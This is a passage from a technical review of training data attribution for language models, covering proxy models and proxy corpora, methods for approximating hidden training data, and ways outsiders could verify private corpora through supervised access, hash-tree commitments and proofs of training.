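Matlin and colleagues believe attribution can still help choose pretraining data. Because a ranking of documents applies only to the model and corpus that produced it, they propose using the ranking to find a general property of useful text, such as a way of organising an explanation, rather than select documents by rank. They would then build a simple classifier that can detect this property in any corpus without computing gradients.

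They describe an experiment that could prove them wrong, but they don't report running any. Researchers would train a model with 410 million or 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, save ten checkpoints, and use attribution to look for a promising property. They would then build a classifier for that property and use it to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate pool of 20 billion. Finally, they would train a new 1-billion-parameter model on the chosen text.

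The baselines would be methods that take less computation, such as choosing text that a small model predicts well or badly, using an existing quality classifier, or adjusting the mixture of subjects. Each baseline would get the same total compute budget, including the computation used to discover the property. A baseline that needs less computation to choose its text could use the rest to train for longer or try more mixtures.

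Every method would need at least three training runs with different seeds. To win, the attribution-based classifier would have to beat the best competitor by a statistically significant margin on tests not used in the search. It also could not lose more than about half a percentage point of accuracy on other abilities or raise perplexity by more than about 1%. If it failed for two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

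A failure could be the fault of either the property or the influence scores. The suggested checks are to retrain small models to find out which, and to compare the scores with those from methods that follow the training run. Those methods have their own errors, especially for documents from early in training.

The budget rule is very demanding. With a 1-billion-parameter model, computing gradients for all 10 billion tokens at all ten checkpoints would take about as much computation as ten training runs. A competitor could use that computation to train on roughly 100 billion more tokens, passing through the 20-billion-token pool several times. The rule is fair if a developer plans to train only one model. But the main advantage that Matlin and colleagues claim for a general property is that developers can reuse it, and counting all the computation used to discover it against one model leaves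 out that advantage.

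## Attribution when the model or the corpus is closed

The Copenhagen researchers could retrain their models and edit the corpus, but outsiders who study a commercial model usually lack its weights, its training data or both. Someone who has the data but not the model can train a substitute, called a proxy model. In small tests, the best substitutes gave scores almost as good as the real model's. Someone without the data can instead search a public collection, called a proxy corpus, which supports claims about common patterns in text much better than claims about particular documents.

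### Substitutes for a closed model

Zhang and colleagues describe five situations an outsider could face. In all five, the outsider has the complete training data, because the task is undefined without it.

| What the outsider has | Example | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| The type of architecture, and the ability to query the model | GPT-3 | Train a proxy of the same type, and optionally teach it to imitate the model's outputs |
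| Only the type of architecture | A model described in a blog post | Train a proxy of the same type |
| Only the ability to query the model | Suno's music generator | Guess the architecture, and optionally imitate the outputs |
| Nothing | A bank's internal system | Guess the architecture |
| The full design, but no trained copy | A large model before training | Use an untrained model, or one without the final fine-tuning |

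The experiments covered three target models: a classifier that tells cats from dogs, a model that writes piano music, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. Each was trained on about 5,000 examples. TRAK scores were computed on each proxy, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) measured how well they predicted the losses of 50 retrained copies of the target.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS when the proxy imitates the target |
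|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1× | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| | Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25× | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015× | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055× | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31× | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.0013× | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1× | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52× | 0.448 | 0.454 |
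| | 9 layers | 1.49× | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1× | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66× | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | TinyStories GPT-2 | 0.03× | 0.104 | 0.100 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution works if the proxy has the same type of architecture as the target, and that it becomes infeasible if the outsider knows nothing about the architecture. Their scores support a narrower claim, because ResNet-18 did worse than a plain convolutional network even though it is a residual network like ResNet-9. Adding three layers to the music model also cut its score by more than a third.

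All the complete mismatches were in the image test. Nearly all language models are transformers, so an outsider who has to guess the architecture is unlikely to be as wrong as someone who replaces a ResNet with logistic regression. But the GPT-2 test is weak evidence that proxies work for language models, because even a proxy with the same design scored only 0.169. The test also covers only fine-tuning. The TinyStories model was pretrained on simple children's stories, so its lower score may reflect that as well as its small size.

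Imitating the target made little difference. This technique, called distillation, trains the proxy on a combined loss:

αT² × (distance between the two models' output probabilities) + (1 − α) × (ordinary loss).

The researchers set α to 0.9 or 0.99, so imitation dominated. They set T to 2, which flattens the probabilities so that unlikely answers count for more. The proxies' outputs moved closer to the target's, but the largest gain in LDS was about 0.03, and several proxies scored slightly lower. Attribution depends on gradients, and two models can give similar answers but have different gradients.

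A proxy model can produce useful attribution scores without being trained on the data. TRAK scores from randomly initialized models predicted the results of retraining better than chance. GPT-2 without fine-tuning on WikiText-2 scored 0.182, slightly higher than the fine-tuned version's 0.161 in the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues see this as a way to save computation. It also suggests that the scores partly measure how similar two texts are, since a model can register similarity between texts it wasn't trained on.

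They also point out that the LDS tests whether scores fit a training recipe, not one finished model. An outsider asking why a particular commercial model gave an answer needs scores for that model.

Zhang and colleagues assume that outsiders have the training data, and they justify this by citing disclosure laws and bills, including the EU's AI Act, which requires summaries of training data. But a summary isn't enough to train a proxy model or compute a document's gradient.

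### Do small models respond to data as large ones do?

A proxy for a large language model usually has to be much smaller than the original. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a change of training data affects small and large models in the same way. Their large model had 760 million parameters, and their proxies had as few as about 40 million. They trained a model of each size on each of ten datasets. Six came from particular sources, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers, and selection algorithms had chosen the other four. They then checked whether the datasets that gave the large model a low loss on a test also did so for the small models.

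The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy, which took 175 times less computation to train, correlated strongly with those of the large model. For the smallest proxy, which took 370 times less, the correlation remained strong on four of the six tests but weakened on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. A proxy could be informative even when its own answers were no better than guesses. Agreement on individual questions varied more. It was high for most questions in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, but weaker for SQuAD.

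Replacing Wikipedia with scientific papers changes a model far more than removing one document does, so these results are weak evidence about tracing a single output. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest model had an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the largest model's own scores. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that proxies trained with 175 to 370 times less computation can reproduce attribution results, but those ratios come from the whole-dataset comparison. In Cohere's work, the same documents had almost unrelated scores under two language models that differed only fivefold in size.

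In a related test on language models, Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution scores from a proxy to choose pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter model, and compared the result with training on random text. The benefit began to shrink once the proxy took about four times less computation to train than the large model, a much smaller margin than 175. Still, they estimate that attribution over 80 million training examples takes about 82 times less computation with a 125-million-parameter model than with an 8-billion-parameter one.

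### Substitutes for a closed corpus

A proxy model cannot replace a missing corpus, so researchers search public text instead. Ai2 built Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens, partly for this purpose. In *Dolma* (2024), Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues say they followed known recipes for pretraining data so that others could study current models, "even those developed behind closed doors".

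In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used public collections to explain which novels GPT-4 had memorized. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, hid the only name in each passage, and asked the model to supply it. Always guessing "Mary" would be right 0.6% of the time, and a researcher who tried the task got none right. GPT-4 got 98% right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% for the first Harry Potter book. The researchers then counted how often ten-word strings from each book appeared in four places and correlated the counts with GPT-4's accuracy.

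| Books | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published before 1928 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Published after 1928 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

They defend the substitution by noting that GPT-4's training data probably includes web text, as earlier models' data did. They conclude that GPT-4 memorizes books more thoroughly when passages from them are common on the web, but don't claim that the web copies caused this. They suggest that popularity explains both, because a popular book has more copies online, in libraries and in any large training corpus.

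*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) measured how original a text is by comparing it with RedPajama, a collection with 900 million web documents. For each minimum phrase length, it calculated the share of words in the text that don't belong to any phrase of at least that length with a match in RedPajama, then added up these shares. Human writing scored 52% higher than language models' writing for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches.

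The models included GPT-3, ChatGPT and Llama 2, whose training data is undisclosed. Lu and colleagues argue that these models learned mainly from web text that predates RedPajama's cutoff. They don't extend the argument to GPT-4, because much of its data was newer or private. If a model copied a phrase from a document that RedPajama lacks, the phrase would look original. The resulting error in the models' scores works against the paper's conclusion, which makes the conclusion easier to accept.

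*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), the paper that introduced LoGra, goes further and uses a proxy corpus to pick out individual documents. The researchers applied influence functions to Llama 3 8B Instruct and searched one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They "suppose" that Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens include most of OpenWebText. For an answer about a product that manipulates dreams, the top document was a scientific article about inducing lucid dreams.

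The article is clearly relevant, but that doesn't show that Llama 3 was trained on it, because an influence function gives a score to any text. Even if it was, the search covered at most one fifteen-thousandth of the training data, so more influential documents could easily exist. Cohere's researchers also searched a small sample, but they knew that their models had been trained on it.

### Missing documents

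A proxy corpus can lack documents the model saw, contain documents it never saw, or contain the right kinds of text in the wrong proportions.

Some documents are missing because researchers can't publish everything a company can use privately. Soldaini and colleagues left out Books3, a collection of copyrighted books used to train the first Llama model, because of lawsuits. They also removed personal information and toxic sentences, and kept only English text. To limit costs, they used only 25 of the 97 web snapshots available from Common Crawl, their main source.

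Closed corpora may also contain text that was never public. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o recognized paragraphs from 34 O'Reilly technical books. GPT-4o scored 0.82 for paywalled paragraphs and 0.64 for free samples, on a scale where 0.5 means no recognition and 1 means perfect recognition. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

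A simple illustration shows when missing documents matter most. The 20% in it is an assumption, not a measurement. Suppose that a proxy corpus contains each relevant document from the hidden corpus with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. If there are k relevant documents, the chance that the proxy misses all of them is

(1 − 0.2)^k.

A researcher who knew the 20% figure could estimate k as five times the number of documents found. The last column gives the typical error of that estimate.

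| Relevant documents in the hidden corpus | Chance of missing all of them | Average number found | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 200% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.6 | 115% |
| 10 | 11% | 2 | 63% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 200 | 6% |

A search of the proxy will probably fail if an answer depends on one obscure page, but if the answer depends on a phrase that occurs on a thousand pages, the proxy will contain the phrase and show roughly how common it is.

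However, real corpora don't lose documents independently. If all ten relevant documents are in Books3, a proxy without Books3 misses all ten. More relevant documents help only if they come from sources the proxy covers.

### Documents the model never saw

Suppose the hidden corpus has ten billion documents, the proxy has four billion, and two billion are in both. The proxy then contains 20% of the hidden corpus, but the model was not trained on half of the proxy. A search may return a convincing source that played no part in training, and neither the text nor its influence score would reveal the mistake. Restricting the proxy to text from before the model's cutoff date would remove only documents too recent to have been used in training.

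### Wrong frequencies

A proxy corpus can contain the right documents but misrepresent how often something appeared in training, because the model's developers and the proxy's creators make different choices about which sources to repeat or cut back. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) compared four open corpora and found that the Pile and C4 can be estimated well from each other, while Dolma is hard to estimate from the rest. A proxy that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

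Even with an open model, researchers may search a corpus that differs from the one the model was trained on. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which looks for the source of the phrases that chatbots use in denials, studies OLMo 2 by counting those phrases in Dolma 1.7. The paper acknowledges that OLMo 2 was trained on a somewhat different mixture, so the counts are only approximate.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared Wikipedia page views, a common substitute for training frequencies, with actual counts from Olmo 3's training data. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products across all 7.4 trillion tokens. The average rank correlation between page views and mentions was 0.755 overall, but 0.408 among the most frequently mentioned names and 0.101 among the rarest.

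The choice of names inflates the overall figure. For each type of name, the researchers took the 200 rarest and the 200 most common from a larger sample and left out those in between. A measure that separated the two groups but ranked names at random within each would score 0.75. Page views can therefore distinguish famous names from obscure ones, but they are almost useless for telling which of two obscure names the model saw more often.

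### Why common patterns survive the substitution

The claim that GPT-4 has memorized widely quoted books better rests on relative counts for hundreds of books, so missing copies of one book change the result very little, and errors for different books partly cancel out. The public and hidden corpora also draw on the same web, so a book that is quoted often in one tends to be quoted often in the other. A claim that one page produced one answer is less reliable, because it fails if the public corpus lacks the page that mattered or if the page that the search found was not in the model's training data.

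A correlation that is similar whichever public source is used is weak evidence about the hidden corpus. For books published before 1928, Google, Bing, C4 and the Pile all gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.84, so the result would probably look similar whichever of them GPT-4's training data resembled most. The correlations for newer books were weaker, which could be because the hidden corpus contains copies that the public sources lack, or because few copies of these books are online.

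A proxy corpus is therefore most useful for general explanations, such as whether a model knows more about popular subjects. Even these explanations need caution when they depend on the exact mixture of sources. It is also unclear whether the Olmo 3 map of abilities transfers to other corpora.

### Approximating the data from released weights

Many companies release a model's weights but not its data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to use the weights to find suitable substitutes for the missing text. Their method, SELECT, needs two versions of a model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. If θ₀ and θ_f are the two sets of parameters, a candidate text x scores highly when training on it would move the first model towards the second:

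score(x) = −∇L(x, θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀).

Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores gives many near-duplicates, so SELECT adds texts one at a time and considers the direction of their combined update. It also computes gradients at points along a straight line between θ₀ and θ_f to make up for the missing checkpoints. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, then used SELECT to choose 1,000 texts from a separate public collection. They trained new models on those texts and compared them with models trained on random texts or on the real data.

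| Test | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 topics (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative reviews (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 1B (perplexity, lower is better) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

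SELECT found useful training data but didn't recover the original documents. In the web-text tests, the texts it chose were hardly closer to the real data (a distance of 1.329) than random texts were (1.331). For the 1B model, picking the texts with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as SELECT, with a result of 2.63. SELECT's results improved as the share of real fine-tuning examples mixed into the public collection grew. The method might therefore help locate leaked data, but only if the leaked text is among the candidates.

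These results fit the one-parameter example, in which many different datasets lead to the same fitted value. A set of texts that moves a model in the right direction is a substitute for the training data and isn't evidence of what that data was. Morris and colleagues caution that similar data from the web "may or may not be the exact training data".

SELECT also doesn't reconstruct a pretraining corpus. In pretraining, θ₀ is a set of random starting values, which developers rarely release. The difference between θ₀ and θ_f would combine the effects of trillions of tokens instead of 10,000 examples, and the gradients at the start of such a long run would contain little information about the later steps.

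### Clues in the vocabulary and in memorized books

Other methods estimate only the overall composition of a pretraining corpus. Most developers build a model's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new token, so the order of the tokens reflects how common they were. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) learns the relation between order and frequency from open corpora, then uses it to estimate the shares of tokens and text categories in hidden ones. These estimates describe the text used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the text used to train the model.

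*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses the weights instead. A model stores a vector for each token, and the vector's length (its norm) can indicate how often the token appeared in training. The vocabulary of one Qwen model includes 243 unused entries, which show what the vectors look like for tokens the model has never seen. To convert lengths into frequencies, the researchers still need to know how common other tokens were. Because the training mixture is undisclosed, they assume six possible mixtures of English, Chinese, code and other text, and report how much the estimates vary.

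Weights can also reveal particular texts if the model memorized them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports a memorization rate of 80% for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in Llama 3 70B, but only 0.3% for *Noodles Every Day*, a cookbook. The high rate is strong evidence that the training data included much of Orwell's text, whether in complete copies or in quotations. The cookbook may also have been in the training data, because a model can train on a book without memorizing it.

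## What outsiders can check when the corpus is private

A developer can trace its own model's outputs through a private corpus and publish the results, as Anthropic and Cohere did. Readers then have to trust that the developer's researchers searched the corpus the model was trained on, computed the scores as described, and drew conclusions that the scores support.

### What four studies made public

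| | Anthropic, 2023 | Cohere, 2024 | Google, 2024 | Olmo 3 map, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Only a later version of the 35B model | Not among the released items | Yes |
| Corpus | No | No | Yes (C4) | Yes (Dolma 3) |
| Queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores | For selected passages | Ranks of selected documents | Top-ranked passages only | Category averages, and apparently every individual score |
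| Retrieved documents | Selected passages | Selected documents; examples in the main figure are redacted | Top-ranked passages, in an online viewer | Yes, in the public corpus |

Anthropic's readers can see the least. In one query that Grosse and colleagues print, a user proposes a deal between the assistant's "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules, and the assistant rejects it. The passage they show for the largest model has a score of 0.126 and is about designing an AI agent's objectives. A reader can judge whether that passage is relevant, but can't check the score or see which other passages ranked near it.

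The rule for removing passages with very concentrated influence used a ratio that equals 1/√n when n tokens share the influence equally. It removed passages with a ratio above ⅔, which, if the influence is shared equally, means those where only one or two tokens carry it. An appendix summarises the full list for several queries and marks the passages the rule removed, but readers can't tell what it removed for the other queries.

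Cohere released more. Ruis and colleagues provide all their queries and the model's answers, along with documents that contain answers or show how to calculate a slope. They also report that scores from their internal code correlated at more than 0.99 with scores from a public implementation of EK-FAC. The public 35B model had more training than the version in the study, so an outsider who computed gradients with it would get different numbers. A document's rank also depends on the other 5 million documents in the sample, which remain private.

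The Google study used a public corpus, so an outsider can repeat its BM25 searches, which need only the queries and C4. Repeating the TrackStar searches would require training a new model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4 takes about 1.5 × 10²² operations (by the usual rule of six per parameter per token), or roughly 10,000 hours on an H100 chip. The new model would have different weights, so outsiders could use it to test Chang and colleagues' general findings but not their individual rankings.

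The Olmo 3 map has the most open release, but the team's statements conflict on whether it includes scores for individual documents. The ethics statement in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* says the team will release only category averages, because attribution tools could help people find memorized or sensitive text. The project page also says the team deliberately withheld per-document scores. But the abstract of the paper's August version lists influence scores among the released material, and HCAI-Lab's data page describes per-document scores as public.

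HCAI-Lab's file listing supports the later account. It includes two sets of scores for the four benchmarks, each 396 GB. The study covers 5,678,621 documents and 17,267 benchmark questions, so one 4-byte score for every pair would take 392 GB. HCAI-Lab also says these folders hold the full score matrices. The 31.3 GB bundle that HCAI-Lab recommends as a starting point is too small to contain them. Anyone with enough computing time can recompute the scores, because the Bergson library runs the whole TrackStar method with a single command.

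### What a published document proves

Suppose a developer publishes 20 documents and reports that they had the most influence on an answer. Outsiders can tell that the developer has copies of the documents, but not whether the model trained on them or what else the corpus contained.

Researchers can search the wrong corpus even when everything is public. The *Dolma 3 Pool*, a collection of over 9 trillion tokens, is the raw material for Olmo 3's training data, and Ai2 warns that it is not the training data itself. A researcher who missed the warning could compute influence scores for documents that Olmo 3 never trained on. As Ai2 points out, attribution works only if researchers can confirm that the model trained on the documents.

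Outsiders can't verify the scores from published documents either. Cohere's comparison with public code is good evidence that its software works, but outsiders can't confirm that the software produced the published ranking.

Published examples don't show that the interpretation is right, even if the documents and scores are genuine. If one in a thousand unrelated documents happened to share a theme with the answer, a search of 5 million documents would include 5,000 such coincidences, more than enough to fill a paper with striking examples. To rule this out, a reader needs all the top-ranked documents, including those that seem irrelevant, and a random sample for comparison.

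An open release lets other people test the interpretation. The Olmo 3 team's published category scores were enough to show that one tiny category accounts for much of the contrast between benchmarks. Open corpora also made it possible to repeat the study on other models. According to the August abstract, the forgetting effect held on both Comma and DCLM 7B, but the map was specific to each model and its corpus. This answers a question the June version left open, and it means the Olmo 3 map is not a general guide to where social reasoning comes from.

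### Choosing the method that gives the wanted answer

Even if the corpus and the code are genuine, a developer can still choose among many attribution methods. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how much that choice matters in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* by comparing 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from separate models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random training examples for each of the 35 resulting models.

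For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training examples and used one method's scores to predict which example in each pair another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was generally above 75% only when both methods came from the same family, and even then it fell to 56% for one pair of gradient methods on general instruction data. Between families, only word-based and embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

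The differences also affect the top results, which are what a developer would publish. The researchers compared the five examples that each method ranked as most similar to a given one. Even in the case with the most overlap in each dataset, plain gradients and a method based on BM25 shared only one of five results on the code and fact-tracing data, and two of five on the mathematics data.

Some gradient methods had almost no rank correlation with one that used the Hessian, yet the two kinds predicted each other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth infer that methods can agree on which of two examples matters more while disagreeing on the full ranking. Their test allows a less reassuring explanation. It fits a separate weight for each query, and this weight can be negative, so a method that ranks everything in exactly the reverse order would score 100%. Ignoring ties, the accuracy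 for random pairs is about

(1 + |τ|) / 2,

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation for that query. An accuracy of 75% therefore requires a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is still close to zero, it must be positive for some queries and negative for others. The methods could then disagree about whether a document helped or harmed, which is the most basic thing an attribution is supposed to establish.

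Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could use their results to pick a method that supports a desired claim, even after other methods had failed to support it. For example, suppose an article influenced an answer, but each of four families of methods has an independent 20% chance of missing that influence. A developer who tries all four and reports the most convenient result has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of being able to report that the article had no influence.

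The study covers fine-tuning, so the figures for pretraining could differ. It also measures only how well the methods agree, so it can't show which one is right. But it gives outsiders a good reason to ask developers to name the query, method and settings before running a search, and to report results from more than one family of methods.

### Supervised access

The most direct remedy is to let outsiders work with the corpus on machines the developer controls and take away only approved results. If they can also use the weights and run their own code, they can recompute scores, try other methods and read the documents the developer left out. They still need evidence that the files on those machines are the ones used in training.

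Courts have required a limited form of this for commercial language models. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed to terms that let their representatives inspect its training data on a secured computer without internet access. In a related case, OpenAI provided virtual machines on which lawyers and experts for the *New York Times* and other publishers could search the data.

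That inspection also showed the weakness of relying on the developer's machines. In November 2024, the publishers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had then erased their results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. It blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. The publishers needed only a text search, because they were looking for copies of their articles. An attribution study would also need the model's weights and far more computing time.

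### Queries that the developer runs

Outsiders could instead send queries to the developer, who would search the private corpus and return the results. According to Liu and colleagues, OLMoTrace can work for any language model whose provider has the full training data. Ai2's public service shows that such searches are practical across trillions of tokens, and a developer could use an index of compressed gradients like Google's to answer queries about influence.

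A developer can prove that a document is in the corpus by searching for it and returning its text, but a search that returns nothing doesn't prove that the document is absent, because the developer could have removed embarrassing results. Outsiders can catch some failures by including control queries, such as famous passages that almost any web corpus contains. But a developer could answer all the control queries correctly and still hide one publisher's articles.

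### Committing to a corpus without showing it

A cryptographic commitment prevents the developer from changing the corpus later undetected. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short number so that nobody can find another text with the same number. A hash tree combines the hashes of many documents into a single hash.

For example, a corpus might consist of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. A toy hash of a number x is the last two digits of 37x + 11. The combined hash of two neighbouring hashes a and b is the last two digits of 3a + 7b + 2.

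```
                70
             /      \
          41          35
         /  \        /  \
       48    85    22    81
       |     |     |     |
       1     2     3     10
```

The developer publishes only the number at the top, 70, which is called the root. To prove later that the 10 was in the corpus, the developer reveals the 10 and the two hashes needed to reach the root, 22 and 41. A verifier calculates that the 10 hashes to 81, that 22 and 81 combine to 35, and that 41 and 35 combine to 70. The verifier doesn't see the other three numbers. If the developer had replaced the 10 with a 7, the root would have been 31.

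Anyone could forge this toy version, but real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce 256-bit outputs. The proofs stay short even for a corpus as large as Dolma 3, where the path from any of its 1.26 billion different documents to the root would have at most 31 hashes, or about 1 KB. The developer should add a secret random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could guess a document and check whether its hash matches one the developer has revealed.

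If the developer publishes the root of a hash tree over its corpus before a dispute begins, it can't later add or remove documents without detection. When the developer runs a query, it can then prove that each returned document was in the committed corpus, but not that the search returned every relevant document. If the hashes are sorted, the developer can also prove that an exact text is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes between which its hash would fall. This doesn't rule out near-copies, because changing one comma gives a text a completely different hash. The commitment also doesn't prove that the model was trained on the committed corpus. Anthropic and Cohere did not publish commitments with their studies, although hashing a corpus takes very little computation compared with training on it.

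### Proofs of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check whether a model's weights came from a given corpus. The developer gives a verifier the training data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier reruns part of the training from one checkpoint and checks whether the result matches the next, allowing for small differences between chips.

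Rerunning the whole training process would take as much computation as the original, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud add a faster test. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well. If the developer used a document between two checkpoints, the loss on that document at the second checkpoint should usually be lower than the loss on similar text from elsewhere in the corpus. This test can expose a developer who swaps in harmless documents afterwards. They also tie the random seed to a hash of the data, which makes it harder for the developer to choose a convenient starting point or data order.

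These checks were tested on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on some of the Pythia models. They are weakest against small amounts of hidden data. Suppose a developer saves a training run as 150 segments and secretly adds a few pages to one of them. A verifier who reruns ten segments at random has a 6.7% chance of choosing the altered one. The faster test doesn't help much, because it checks the documents that the developer declares. This is a serious gap for attribution, since an undeclared document may be the one that influenced the output. The verifier also has to see the training data, so this proof needs supervised access as well.

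*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) improves parts of the procedure by recording how the original chip rounded its results, so that an auditor with a different chip can reproduce the run exactly. If the results differ, the trainer and auditor can use a hash tree of checkpoints to find the first training step at which they disagree. The paper demonstrates this on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

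Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, so it would not need to show anyone the training data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes for a classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run would take four years, even with a model and batches that small.

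All these proofs concern training, not attribution. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could also show that a published influence score came from the committed weights and document. But the developer would have to prove a gradient calculation for every document searched, which would take roughly as much work as proving the training run.

### Why developers keep their corpora private

Copyright is probably the hardest objection to overcome. Publishing a corpus shows rights holders exactly which works the developer copied and distributes those works to everyone else. Developers could train only on public-domain and openly licensed text, as Comma's developers did, but this excludes most modern books and journalism. Supervised access avoids distributing the works but still carries legal risk, because inspectors might find evidence of infringement. Developers therefore have the least reason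 to offer access voluntarily when a corpus is likely to contain such evidence, which is also when outsiders most want to inspect it.

Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish a corpus than to bar all inspection of it. Web text contains personal details, and a searchable copy would make them easier to find. The Olmo 3 team had this concern about document scores even though its corpus was already public. But inspectors can work under confidentiality rules, and a cryptographic commitment that uses secret random numbers reveals none of the text.

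Developers also want to protect their choice of data from competitors. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing the dataset. Competitors would learn nothing useful from a hash, and a developer could delay inspection until a newer model had replaced the one trained on the corpus. A delay is less acceptable if people are still using the older model and want to know why it behaves as it does.

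Official summaries of training data avoid most of these objections because they reveal little. The European Commission's 2025 template asks developers to name large public datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most text. A domain can contain millions of pages, so knowing its name isn't enough to trace an output to a particular page.
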